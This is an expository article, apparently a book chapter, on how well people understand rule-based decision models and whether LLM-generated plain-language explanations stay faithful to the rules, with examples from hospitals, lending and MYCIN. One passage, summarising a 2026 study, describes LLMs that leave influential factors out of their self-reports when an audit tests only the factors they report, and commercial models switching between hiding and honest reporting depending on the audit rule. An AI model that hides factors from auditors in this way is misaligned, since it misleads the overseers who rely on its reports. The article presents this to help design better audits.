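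Participants took about 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept once and then used its name than when the rules spelled it out each time. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that combining two lines may have taken readers longer than reading one long line. The result might be different with a familiar word, which they list as a question for further research.

Speed and accuracy also depended on the task. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer on counterfactual questions than on simulation, and got them wrong more often. Verification also tended to be slower than simulation, although it only required a yes or no. Lage and colleagues think participants first worked out the answer themselves and then compared it with the one they were given. A ward manager may therefore save no time by checking a recommendation against the rules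 instead of applying them directly.

None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy, but this doesn't mean that people understand long rule sets as well as short ones, because the longest rule sets had only ten lines. The researchers also told participants to put accuracy before speed, and excluded people who could not do the practice questions. Accuracy was much lower in earlier pilots with time pressure.

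Other experiments have had conflicting results on model size. According to Lage and colleagues, some earlier studies found that people had more trouble predicting the output of longer models, while others found that larger models could be easier to interpret. They suggest that the studies may have used different tasks or meant different things by "interpretable". Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, look for the most useful subset of rules to teach people who will classify cases themselves. More rules contain more knowledge, but too many overload the learner.

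### The same policy as a table

Layout can make a large difference to how well people use rules, even when the content stays the same. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables with trees, ordinary IF-THEN rules and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several features in a weighted sum. People using tables answered more accurately, faster and with more confidence, and most participants preferred tables.

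Here is the hospital's policy as a decision table:

| Earlier admissions | Lives alone? | Under 65 | 65 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes or no | Letter | Letter |
| One | No | Letter | Letter |
| One | Yes | Telephone | Telephone |
| Two or more | No | Letter | Nurse |
| Two or more | Yes | Telephone | Nurse |

The table does not depend on rule order or unwritten conditions. It also makes changes easier to foresee, because the reader can look at the next cell. In the fourth row, a patient gets a letter at 64 and a nurse at 65, an odd result that is harder to see in the three printed rules.

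Decision tables grow quickly with the number of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions can produce 1,024 combinations, and merging rows shortens the table only if many of them lead to the same action. Tables therefore suit small policies, which are also the easiest to read in other formats.

In a pilot for their experiments, Lage and colleagues turned the rules into paragraphs. Participants seemed to find the original lines easier to follow. The comparison was informal, and the paragraphs did not come from a language model, but the result is a reason not to assume that prose is easier to use than a well-arranged set of rules.

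### EVOTER's heart-failure rules

The rule set that EVOTER evolved for heart-failure patients is a much harder case than anything in these experiments. It has 46 rules and a default, and many of the rules are redundant, which doesn't help the reader. Shahrzad and colleagues describe redundancy as common in evolved solutions. They think it helps the search, because a random change is less likely to ruin a rule set that has redundant rules.

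To shorten the set, they removed every rule that matched none of the 300 patient records, which left 29 lines, including the default. They argue that the recommendations are easier to interpret and explain because only about four rules match a given patient on average.

But a doctor doesn't know in advance which four. To work out a recommendation by hand, the doctor has to check the conditions of all 28 remaining rules, many of which compare two measurements after multiplying each by a decimal. The doctor then has to find the matching rule with the highest weight. With a tree of similar size, the doctor would answer only the questions along one path.

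A computer could check the rules and display only the four that match. This would make it much easier to see why a patient got a recommendation, but not to see what would change it. If the patient's blood pressure rose, one of the 24 hidden rules might start to match and outweigh the others. To find out, the doctor would have to check the full set again or use the computer to test the change.

Pruning could also change what a rule set recommends for new patients. Shahrzad and colleagues call the shorter set functionally equivalent to the original, and it does give the same recommendations for the 300 patients in the data. But a pruned rule that matched none of those patients could match a new one, and if that rule had the highest weight, the two sets could recommend different things.

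The claim that this set is easy to interpret is based on counts of rules, without a test with doctors. Many students struggled with short ordered lists, so probably few doctors could apply the 29 lines reliably without help. The rules are still transparent in the sense that an auditor with enough time can trace any recommendation, but most people would expect much more from a policy that anyone can read.

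### Noticing that a rule is wrong

The best argument for readable models is that experts can catch their mistakes. Lage and colleagues cite a well-known example from 2015, in which researchers inspected a model and found it had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed less care could have put them in danger.

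Bastani and colleagues had a similar experience. Their decision tree for diabetes risk classed some patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low-risk if they had any of several other diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. A physician told them that these diagnoses had no known connection with diabetes risk, but suggested that patients with a diagnosis had at least seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. The data fitted this explanation, since patients in this group with no earlier visits had a higher risk than those with one.

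In both cases, experts found the problem because they had medical knowledge that was not in the model. A person could answer every simulation question correctly and still miss it. The alien experiments could not test whether people find such problems, because nobody knows what is good for an alien. Lage and colleagues leave the study of error-finding to future work and note that a fair test needs participants with similar knowledge of the subject.

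These examples show that readers sometimes catch mistakes, but not how often they miss them. Readers could miss an error in the surrogate, for instance, if the resulting rule looks sensible.

Approval from experts can also be weak evidence. Shahrzad and colleagues report that emergency physicians found EVOTER's rules for predicting dangerously low blood pressure meaningful. The rules' false positive rate, which nobody could have learned by reading them, was 39.4%, so about two in five patients who were not heading for an episode would have set off an alarm.

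People's sense of what makes a good rule may also mislead them. Developers usually assume that shorter rules are easier to accept. Johannes Fürnkranz, Tomáš Kliegr and Heiko Paulheim questioned this in a 2020 paper. Using about 3,000 judgments collected online, they found no strong preference for short rules, and on some topics a weak preference for longer ones. They measured plausibility, or how willing people are to accept a rule as an explanation, but not whether people could apply it.

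One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a less detailed one that includes it. For example, "patients over 65 who live alone and have trouble with their medicines often return to hospital" is more convincing than "patients over 65 often return to hospital" because the details suggest a story. The longer version may even be more accurate, but it covers fewer patients, so the hospital will usually have fewer past cases to support it. A reader impressed by the details may overlook this.

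Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim also discuss the recognition heuristic, a tendency to favour things one has heard of. A condition about blood pressure might seem more convincing than one about an unfamiliar blood test just because it is more familiar. Since they found only a weak preference for longer rules, and only in some subjects, these biases probably don't dominate people's judgments. But the biases can still make a rule seem right for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

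### Whether seeing rules improves decisions

Even people who understand rules may not decide better with them. Van der Waa and colleagues tested this by asking healthy volunteers to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and were using a system that advised them on their insulin dose. Some saw rules that explained the advice, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Others saw similar past situations or no explanation.

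As the researchers expected, rules improved understanding, though only slightly. They defined understanding as knowing what the system would do in a new situation and why. Rules also seemed to persuade people to follow the advice, even when it was wrong. The researchers had expected little persuasive effect, because a threshold contains no argument that the advice is right. Neither rules nor examples led to more correct decisions than no explanation.

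Van der Waa and colleagues think this happened because both kinds of explanation covered only one decision and left out the reasons behind it. A person who learns that 10 degrees is the threshold can predict the next piece of advice, but still doesn't know why temperature should affect insulin or when the system is wrong. Showing the complete policy might work better, and real patients might use their own experience to reject bad advice, but the experiment tested neither possibility.

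In 2021, Yasmeen Alufaisan and colleagues reported a similar result for two other tasks, predicting whether defendants would reoffend and whether people had high incomes. Participants decided without help, with an AI system's prediction, or with the prediction and an IF-THEN rule explaining it. The prediction tended to improve their accuracy, but the study found no conclusive evidence that adding the rule improved it further.

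More detail can also make people too willing to follow advice. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also caused over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, avoided over-reliance but reduced trust.

In a study published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people catch its mistakes. The models estimated apartment prices with a simple formula rather than rules. Some participants could see the formula, and others saw only the estimates. People who saw a formula with few features were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they did not follow those estimates more closely. People who could see the formula were also worse at noticing and correcting large errors.

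The researchers suspect that people were overloaded with information, and that those busy with the formula paid less attention to what was unusual about the apartment. The same could happen on a ward. A manager who carefully checks that the man of 64 is under 65 and lives with his family will find that the letter follows from the rules, but may not ask why someone with five earlier admissions is getting it.

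## Whether a plain-language version says what the rule says

A ward manager who cannot follow Rule 1 will act on the paragraph that explains it, so the paragraph has to lead to the same action as the rules for every patient. Developers often assume that it does.

### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the prose and the rules lead to the same action. Write R(x) for the action that the rules give for case x, and T(x) for the action that someone following the text would take. Over N cases,

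fidelity = (number of cases in which T(x) = R(x)) / N.

For the hospital's policy, 12 types of patient cover every possibility: under 65 or not, with no, one, or two or more earlier admissions, living alone or not. Suppose an LLM leaves the age condition out of Rule 1 and writes:

> Send a nurse to patients with two or more earlier admissions. Telephone other patients who live alone and have been admitted before. Send everyone else a letter.

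Two of the 12 types now get the wrong action. Patients under 65 with two or more earlier admissions get a nurse, but those who live alone should get a call and the others a letter. Fidelity is 10/12, or 83%.

That figure counts every type equally. If 40% of the hospital's real patients belonged to those two types, only 60% would get the right action. A high average can also hide a serious mistake. Even with 99% fidelity, the other 1% could be the patients for whom a drug is dangerous.

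Restatements can go wrong in several ways:

| Error | What the LLM writes | A patient it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Condition dropped | "Patients of 65 or over get a nurse." | A man of 70 with no earlier admissions, who should get a letter |
| Condition reversed | "Telephone patients who live with family and have been admitted before." | A woman of 40 who lives alone and has one earlier admission, who should get a call |
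| Condition added | "Frail patients of 65 or over with two or more earlier admissions get a nurse." | A fit woman of 70 with two earlier admissions, who should get a nurse |
| Threshold blurred | "Older patients with several earlier admissions get a nurse." | Anyone of 65 or over with exactly two earlier admissions |
| Order lost | "Patients who live alone and have been admitted before get a telephone call." | A woman of 70 who lives alone and has three earlier admissions, who should get a nurse |

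The sentence in the last row restates Rule 2 accurately but misdescribes the policy, because Rule 1 comes first. An LLM that receives only the rule that matched a patient cannot take Rule 1 into account.

A plain-language version can also mislead readers about causes, even when it gives the same action as the rule in every case. "She gets a nurse because she is over 65 and has had two earlier admissions" is true if "because" refers to the rule's conditions. But a reader may take it to mean that age causes readmissions, or that nurses help older patients most. Rule 1 contains neither claim, and a fidelity score cannot detect the misunderstanding because the actions still match.

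### Templates, prompts and graders

The safest way to put a rule into words is a fixed template. A programmer writes a sentence with gaps, such as "We recommend [action] because the patient is [age] and has had [number] earlier admissions", and a program fills them in. The program cannot add a made-up reason or make a number less precise. But someone has to write a template for each kind of rule, and any mistake in a template appears in the explanation for every patient it covers. Templates also suit EVOTER's conditions poorly, because a weighted comparison of two features makes an awkward sentence even when carefully worded.

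An LLM is more flexible. BOOLXLLM, the system that Cheng and colleagues tested on a bank's marketing data, learns compact formulas that can be hard to read. One of them contains the expression

Choose1(not March, not April),

which is true if exactly one of the two statements in brackets is true. In March the first is false and the second true, in April it is the other way round, and in any other month both are true. So the expression just means "March or April", and anyone would prefer the English.

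BOOLXLLM's prompt contains the learned rules, one customer's data, and instructions to classify the customer, list the rules that applied and explain the result with "business sense". Ordinary code could do the first two tasks without error. Asking for business sense encourages the LLM to add reasons that aren't in the rule, which is how the tax refunds got into the explanation of the March condition.

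In another example, a 53-year-old customer matched the rule because the bank had last contacted them six days earlier, within the rule's limit of 100 days. The LLM identified the right condition, but wrote that the customer "will subscribe" because recent contact is a strong sign of engagement. The rule doesn't mention engagement, and "will" is much too strong. For the six similar rules that Cheng and colleagues list, only 34% to 42% of the customers each rule picked out signed up.

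The system also groups similar rules and summarizes each group. It describes one group as "High engagement or recently contacted customers", but one rule in that group mentions earlier contact only to exclude calls to people the bank had contacted within the past three days.

Cheng and colleagues write that grounding the explanations in the rules ensures fidelity. They filter out invalid output, such as references to features that don't exist, but they don't report measuring fidelity.

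*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses a second LLM to check the first. The system explains predictions rather than rules, starting from the SHAP value of each fact. The first LLM, called the Narrator, might receive the entry (living area, 2,090 square feet, 16,382) and write that the living space raises the predicted price of a house by about $16,400. The second, called the Grader, compares the text with the entries. It gives 0 or 1 for accuracy, 0 to 2 for completeness and 0 to 4 for how well the text matches the user's preferred style. A formula scores the length. If a text scores badly, the system can show a chart instead.

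At first the Grader often missed errors in narratives that gave the right numbers but reversed an effect. The researchers wrote 50 test narratives, some with deliberate errors, and revised the Grader's instructions until it agreed with people at least 95% of the time. When grading accuracy, it reached 96% agreement, passing one of the 16 inaccurate narratives and rejecting one of the 34 accurate ones. It would probably do worse on new narratives, since the researchers had used these 50 to revise its instructions.

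Making the text sound better seemed to make it less accurate. With the simplest prompt and no examples of the desired style, the Grader marked every narrative accurate. With three or five hand-written examples, the share marked accurate fell to 78%, while scores for style and brevity rose sharply.

Grader errors may account for some of that loss. In one test on PDF files that might contain malware, the Grader rejected every narrative, perhaps because the style examples used phrases such as "the larger file size". It had no typical file size for comparison, so it could not check such phrases. A ward manager who reads "several admissions" has the same problem. The Grader also rejected an accurate narrative which said that a mushroom's lack of odour made the model more likely to class it as poisonous. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training had made the LLM cautious about mushrooms.

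### Training a model to explain its decisions

LEXMA, which another team of Cheng and colleagues built for mortgage applications, relies on training rather than checking. It starts with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and trains it in three stages:

1. The model learns to imitate decisions and explanations that GPT-5 wrote for 30,000 applications. Where GPT-5's decision differed from the lender's, GPT-5 had one chance to reconsider.
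2. For each of 15,000 applications, the model writes a group of complete answers, each with private reasoning, an explanation and a decision. An answer earns 1 if its decision matches the lender's and 0 if not. Training makes answers that beat the group's average more likely. If six answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.75, so each right answer is 0.25 above it and each wrong one 0.75 below.
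3. For 1,000 applications, the model earns points if its explanation to the consumer is readable at American eighth-grade level and contains polite phrases.

None of these rewards measures fidelity. In the second stage, two answers with the same decision earn the same reward, even if one gives the real reasons and the other gives invented ones. Cheng and colleagues argue that because the explanation comes before the decision, rewarding correct decisions favours explanations that lead to them. This is plausible, but the model still has the application and its private reasoning as input when it decides, so its decision need not depend on the explanation.

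In the version for loan officers, LEXMA's decisions matched the lenders' 84.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% for GPT-5 and 87.5% for XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. Lenders approved about 75% of applications, so approving every application would have matched their decisions more often than GPT-5 did.

The researchers also asked people to compare LEXMA's explanations with those of the untrained Qwen model. Three loan professionals preferred LEXMA in 24 of their 30 comparisons, and online participants preferred it in 418 of 536. Both groups rated qualities such as relevance, clarity and trustworthiness. They could not have judged fidelity, because LEXMA has no printed rule to compare its explanations with. The two models could also reach different decisions on the same application, so some people may have preferred LEXMA's decision rather than its explanation.

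Cheng and colleagues designed the third stage to change the tone and leave the decisions alone, and they report that it did. Their own figures suggest otherwise. For consumers, the model's F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy, stayed at 0.893, but its two components moved in opposite directions:

| | Before tone training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lender-approved applications that the model approved | 88.9% | 96.7% |
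| Share of the model's approvals that the lender had approved | 89.8% | 83.0% |

If lenders approved 75% of the applications, these figures imply that training the model for politeness raised its approval rate from about 74% to about 87%. It now denied only about 40% of the applications that lenders had denied, compared with 70% before. The version for loan officers still approved about 74%. So for at least one application in eight, the loan officer would read an explanation of a denial and the consumer would read an explanation of an approval.

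### Seven diabetes rules and their translation

Shahrzad and colleagues print both EVOTER's rules for hospital patients with diabetes and a human expert's plain-English version, so readers can check the translation line by line, which is rarely possible. Each rule recommends a drug or a combination of drugs, and the surrogate model predicted that 99% of patients treated by these rules would go home and not return to the hospital.

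In the rules, diag1, diag2 and diag3 are a patient's first, second and third diagnoses, and age[60–70) means 60 or over but under 70. Shahrzad and colleagues state that the features are binary, so each is 1 if it is true of the patient and 0 if not. That makes it possible to work out exactly whom each rule covers:

| Rule | Printed condition | Whom it covers | Expert's English |
|---|---|---|---|
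| 1. Metformin-pioglitazone | diag1.injury ≤ 2.2 × diag1.respiratory AND diag2.neoplasms > 33 | Nobody | Respiratory problem but not a neoplasms problem |
| 2. Glyburide | age[60–70) ≥ 1.2 × age[10–20) | Everyone except those aged 10 to 19 | Any age except 60 to 70 |
| 3. Glipizide-metformin | diag2.diabetes ≥ 0.82 × diag1.digestive | Everyone except those with a digestive first diagnosis and a second diagnosis other than diabetes | Diabetes diagnosis |
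| 4. Pioglitazone | admission.Court/Law ≥ 1.045 × diag3.circulatory | Everyone without a circulatory third diagnosis | Circulatory diagnosis |
| 5. Tolazamide | age[80–90) ≥ 2.29 × admission.Newborn | Everyone except newborn admissions | Newborn admission |
| 6. Insulin | Seven conditions (below) | See below | See below |
| 7. Glipizide | Default | Anyone no other rule covers | None of the above |

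Rule 4 is the easiest to check, because two yes-or-no features have only four combinations:

| Sent by court or law | Circulatory diagnosis | Comparison | Rule 4 applies? | English applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 ≥ 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 ≥ 0 | Yes | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 ≥ 1.045 | No | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 ≥ 1.045 | No | Yes |

The English version is wrong in every row, so its fidelity to this rule is zero. If the coefficient were 0.99 instead of 1.045, the rule would apply in the last row, and whether a court had sent the patient would make a difference.

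By the same arithmetic, the English version of Rule 5 is the opposite of the actual rule. It recommends tolazamide, a pill for adults with type 2 diabetes, for newborns, while the actual rule recommends it for everyone except newborns.

For Rule 2, the translation excludes the wrong age group:

| Age | Comparison | Rule 2 applies? | English applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 19 | 0 ≥ 1.2 | No | Yes |
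| 60 to 69 | 1 ≥ 0 | Yes | No |
| Any other | 0 ≥ 0 | Yes | Yes |

The two versions agree on eight of the ten age bands from 0 to 100, so fidelity is 80%. The share of patients treated correctly would be lower than that if many were in their sixties, as is likely in a hospital that treats diabetes.

The plain-language version of Rule 3 omits the digestive condition, and its phrase "diabetes diagnosis" is ambiguous. If the phrase means any diabetes diagnosis, it covers every patient in the data, because the researchers included only hospital stays with diabetes on record. If it means diabetes as the second diagnosis, it leaves out most of the people the rule covers.

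Rule 1 can never apply, because it requires a feature that is always 0 or 1 to be greater than 33. In an earlier version of the paper, Shahrzad and colleagues limit such constants to the range of the feature, so 33 may be a misprint, perhaps for 0.33. But then the rule would require the second diagnosis to be a neoplasm (a tumour), which the plain-English version excludes.

Rule 6 has seven conditions, and a patient must meet all of them to get insulin:

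| Printed condition | Meaning | Expert's English |
|---|---|---|
| age[30–40) ≤ 0.47 × age[50–60) | Not aged 30 to 39 | Aged 30 to 60 |
| admission.Newborn ≤ 0.47 × age[50–60) | Not a newborn admission | Omitted |
| diag2.respiratory ≥ 1.86 × diag3.musculoskeletal | No musculoskeletal third diagnosis | Has a musculoskeletal diagnosis |
| diag1.diabetes ≥ 1.42 × age[30–40) | Not aged 30 to 39 | Omitted |
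| 0.18 × gender ≥ 0.38 × race.Asian | Not Asian | Not Asian |
| 0.12 × race.AfricanAmerican ≥ 0.15 × admission.Court/Law | Not sent by court or law | Not sent by court or law |
| 0.03 × race.Hispanic ≤ 0.76 × admission.Emergency.Room | If Hispanic, admitted through the emergency room | Admitted in emergency |

Only two of the seven are right. The last one matters most, because it treats patients differently by ethnicity:

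| Hispanic | Emergency room | Comparison | Condition met? | English condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ 0 | Yes | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 ≤ 0.76 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 ≤ 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 ≤ 0.76 | Yes | Yes |

Patients who are not Hispanic meet this condition however they came to the hospital, but Hispanic patients meet it only if they came through the emergency room. The plain-language version wrongly applies the emergency-room requirement to everyone. Shahrzad and colleagues make the same mistake in their own text when they simplify the condition to "emergency".

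They present the translation as a way to make biases easier to see. Their example is the condition about Asian patients, which they consider medically justified. A doctor who read only the English would find that condition but miss the one about Hispanic patients. In their 2025 summary, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen still describe a single "race-conditioned clause" that clinicians could inspect or remove.

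The combined effect on one patient can be large. Take a white woman of 65 who came in through the emergency room, with kidney disease as her first diagnosis, diabetes as her second and heart disease as her third:

- The printed rules match her to glyburide, glipizide-metformin, tolazamide and insulin.
- The English matches her to glipizide-metformin and pioglitazone.

Neither version is enough to tell us what she would get. Shahrzad and colleagues explain that weights are used to choose between matching rules in this task, but they don't give the weights for these rules.

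The expert also confirmed that the rules formed a meaningful treatment policy. It isn't clear whether the expert was judging the printed rules or the translation, and approving one would not mean approving the other. We also can't infer from these mistakes how often an LLM would go wrong. A current LLM might well handle these comparisons better if someone told it that the features are 0 or 1, and a short program would get them all right.

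### Audits of explanations written by language models

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system that estimates whether loan applicants will default, using data on 32,581 applications. It averages the SHAP and LIME scores for each fact about the applicant and passes the four with the largest effects to an LLM, which writes two or three sentences. The prompt tells the LLM how each fact changed the estimated risk. Pratama and Tseng then check the text in three ways:

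- **Membership:** every factor the text mentions was among those supplied.
- **Direction:** if the text describes a factor as raising or lowering risk, the scores agree.
- **Coverage:** the text mentions the factor with the largest effect.

They applied these checks to one applicant, a renter of 34 with an income of $92,000 who wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The system put the risk of default at 94%. The explanation failed all three checks:

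| Factor | Effect on estimated risk | In the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raised it most (+0.33) | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Raised it | Raised it |
| Venture loan | Lowered it (−0.07) | Raised it |
| Income | Lowered it (−0.06) | Raised it |
| Age | Lowered it slightly (−0.01), and not supplied as a main factor | Raised it |

Pratama and Tseng suggest that the LLM's prior beliefs about credit overrode the scores. That could explain the errors on the venture loan and age, but a belief that high incomes are good would have made the LLM more likely to get income right. Perhaps it treated everything it mentioned as a reason for the high risk.

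Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that one applicant's case cannot show how often such failures happen. They used phi-2, a small LLM from 2023, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the case does show that careful instructions don't always prevent them, and that a simple automatic check could have stopped this text from reaching anyone.

The scores were also unreliable. Across 100 applicants, income pushed the estimate in its more common direction only 53% of the time, so knowing how income affected one applicant's estimate is almost no help in predicting its effect on the next applicant's. SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important factors, but not consistently on their order. A text could also pass every check and still mislead. Previous defaults ranked 16th of 17 factors because the lender's loan grade already reflected them, so an applicant whose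 old default had led to a poor grade might never learn that the default mattered.

Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, audited far more explanations. Their system advises whether high-school students should take advanced mathematics. A statistical model estimates how much the course would raise each student's chance of going to a four-year college, and a formula breaks the estimate down. For one student, the formula starts from the average effect, a rise of 22.9 percentage points. It subtracts 4.6 points for attending a private school, 4.1 for high mathematics achievement and 1.6 for the combination of that achievement with the school's climate. It adds 3.8 points for below-average socioeconomic status and 3.1 for expecting to complete a bachelor's degree. Another 2.0 points, which these facts don't explain, bring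 the estimate to 21.5.

A large LLM turns thousands of these breakdowns into prose. The researchers then train a small LLM on the results so that it can produce an estimate, an explanation and a recommendation directly from a student's details.

The audit has four layers. The first checks that the sums add up and that every number in the prose comes from the breakdown. The second checks that the explanation cites facts that influence the effect. The third compares the recommendation with the correct one, or with the statistical model's if the correct one is unknown. The fourth checks for students who are told to take the course even though it would harm them.

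Pan and colleagues first ran the system on artificial data with known effects, repeating each test five times. In some tests the small LLM learned from the true effects, and in others from the statistical model's estimates:

| What the LLM learned from | Share of cases that benefit | Explanations that passed the first layer | Harmed cases with a recommendation to go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 72.5% | 99.8% | 2.8% |
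| Estimates | 72.5% | 99.8% | 36.5% |
| True effects | 97.1% | 99.8% | 28.9% |
| Estimates | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% |

The explanations were equally tidy whether the advice was nearly always safe or always wrong for the people it could hurt. Most of the harm came from the statistical model's errors, which the LLM repeated in fluent prose.

The pattern was similar with real data. Of the explanations for 1,834 students, 98.8% passed the first layer. The statistical model had recommended against the course for 34 of these students, but the small LLM recommended it to all 34. Its recommendations matched the statistical model's 98.1% of the time, the same rate as a rule that recommends the course to everyone. Nobody knows whether the course would have harmed those 34 students, since the statistical model may have been wrong about them.

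The first layer could not catch this because it compares the prose with the small LLM's own breakdown. If the LLM wrongly estimates a benefit of 5 points and then breaks those 5 points down consistently, the explanation passes. An audit of a rule-set policy could fail in the same way if it checked the prose against the LLM's statement of the rule instead of the original rule.

Audits can also encourage omissions. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an LLM that reports how much each part of its input influenced its answer. An auditor can test a part by changing it a few times and counting how often the answer changes. If the auditor saves money by testing mainly the parts that the LLM reports as important, the LLM has an incentive to hide important parts.

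Suppose changing one part alters the answer half the time, and the auditor runs three tests. Even an accurate report of 0.5 will differ from the test result by chance, with an average squared error of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083. If the penalty is the squared error, the LLM can avoid it by reporting 0, because then nobody tests that part. The auditor can prevent this by reserving some tests for parts chosen without regard to the report.

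When Zhang and colleagues spelled out the payoffs to five commercial LLMs, the models almost always switched between hiding and honest reporting depending on the audit rule. An LLM that doesn't know the payoffs may behave differently, though training against such an audit could teach it the same habit. An auditor should therefore look for each of the printed conditions of a rule in its plain-language version, because checking only the conditions that version mentions would miss any that were left out.

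### Translating the prose back

When there is a printed rule set, a hospital can test the prose more strictly with a round trip:

1. An LLM or a person puts the rules into prose.
2. A second translator, who has not seen the rules, turns the prose back into formal conditions.
3. A program applies both sets of conditions to every possible case.
4. If any case gets a different action, the hospital corrects the prose or uses a template instead.

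A computer can do the third step almost instantly for small policies. The hospital's policy needs 12 cases. Rule 6 of the diabetes policy uses 12 yes-or-no features, which makes 4,096 combinations, some impossible because nobody is in two age groups at once. This check would have found every error that the tables above show in the expert's translation. Larger rule sets can have too many combinations to list, so the program would have to either sample cases, which might miss a rare disagreement, or use logical methods to search for one.

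The second step is the weak point. An LLM that reads "older patients with several earlier admissions" may guess "65 or over" and "two or more" because those are common cut-offs. The prose then passes the check, even though it gives neither number and a ward manager might take it to mean 75 and four. This is more likely if the same LLM does both translations, because it may interpret vague phrases the same way it uses them. The hospital could use several translators and treat any disagreement as a sign that the prose is vague. A translator can also misread a good sentence and raise a false alarm.

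A round trip also tests only conditions and actions. If the prose adds a reason, such as that a visiting nurse can check a patient's medicines, the second translator has nowhere to put it in a rule and will leave it out. The two sets of rules can then match perfectly even if the reason is false. To catch such additions, someone has to mark every sentence with no counterpart in the rules and find separate evidence for it.

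A plain-language version that matches the rules exactly may not be much easier to read than the rules. An exact version of Rule 2 that stands on its own would be "Telephone patients who live alone and have one or more earlier admissions, unless they are 65 or over and have two or more." Most people would probably rather read "Telephone patients who live alone and have been in hospital before." But that version gives the wrong instruction for every patient aged 65 or over who lives alone and has been admitted at least twice.

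## How well a recommendation is supported, and how prose can overstate it

The sentence "Send a nurse to patients aged 65 or over who have had two or more earlier admissions" restates Rule 1 exactly. It would read the same whether the rule came from a large trial or from a doctor's hunch. A ward manager judging the recommendation needs to know its support, meaning the evidence that a nurse's visit works better for these patients than a telephone call or a letter. The rule doesn't contain that evidence, so even an exact restatement can't convey it.

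### Rules without reasons

Researchers faced this problem long before LLMs. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that used hundreds of IF-THEN rules to diagnose serious infections and recommend antibiotics. MYCIN could print its rules in English, and doctors could ask about its reasoning. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue that both experts and nonexperts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

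MYCIN explained its reasoning by showing more rules. In one printed session, the program asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", someone with weak defences against infection. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule that uses the answer. After two more WHYs, it prints a rule linking corticosteroids to certain bacterial causes of meningitis. It never explains that steroids weaken the immune response, because that fact is not in the program.

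*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article by William Clancey, describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule didn't include the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he knew what all the words meant but didn't understand why the rule was correct.

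The missing reason matters when a case is unusual. If an infection may kill a child and tetracycline would stop it, a doctor who knows the rule is meant to prevent stained teeth can decide to break it. Without that reason, the doctor can't tell whether the drug would do something far worse.

Some of MYCIN's rules included numbers called certainty factors. For a patient with a very low white blood cell count, one rule gave *E. coli* a factor of 0.75. Clancey explains that such factors generally mixed probability with a judgment about how important it was to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment. Anyone who translated the factor as "75% likely" would have presented that mixture as a probability alone.

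A reason can also satisfy people without being true. Medical students learned to connect low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by imagining bacteria eating the glucose. Research discredited that explanation, though Clancey still considers it a useful memory aid. It would be much less useful in deciding when to make an exception.

Clancey could consult the doctors who had written MYCIN's rules, although doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct. An evolved rule has no author to consult. If EVOTER had produced Rule 1, an LLM could still give a sensible medical reason for visiting older patients, but only the past records and the surrogate's forecasts could support the rule.

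### Twenty patients or two thousand

Suppose 20 past patients met the conditions of Rule 1 and got a nurse, and 18 of them stayed out of hospital for the next 30 days. An LLM could accurately write that nine in ten such patients stayed out of hospital, but it could write the same sentence if the numbers were 1,800 out of 2,000.

The difference is in how far the true rate could be from 90%. A common way to calculate this is the Wilson interval:

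(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of patients, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

| | 18 of 20 | 1,800 of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 90% | 90% |
| 95% Wilson interval | 70% to 97% | 89% to 91% |

A simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 77% to 103% for the smaller group, but the share of patients kept at home can't exceed 100%.

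Rules in the same rule set can be supported by very different amounts of data. In EVOTER's shortened rule set for heart failure, one rule matched 108 of the 300 patients and another matched only six. Even if all six had done well, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate of good outcomes would run from 61% to 100%. Shahrzad and colleagues suggest using these counts to steer evolution away from rarely used rules, because a very low count may mean that a rule fits quirks of the data. But a plain-language version would normally give each rule a sentence without showing how much data supports it.

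These counts measure coverage, the number of past patients who met a rule's conditions. They don't show how many of those patients received the recommended action, which could be hardly any even for a rule that covers thousands.

### A nurse compared with a letter

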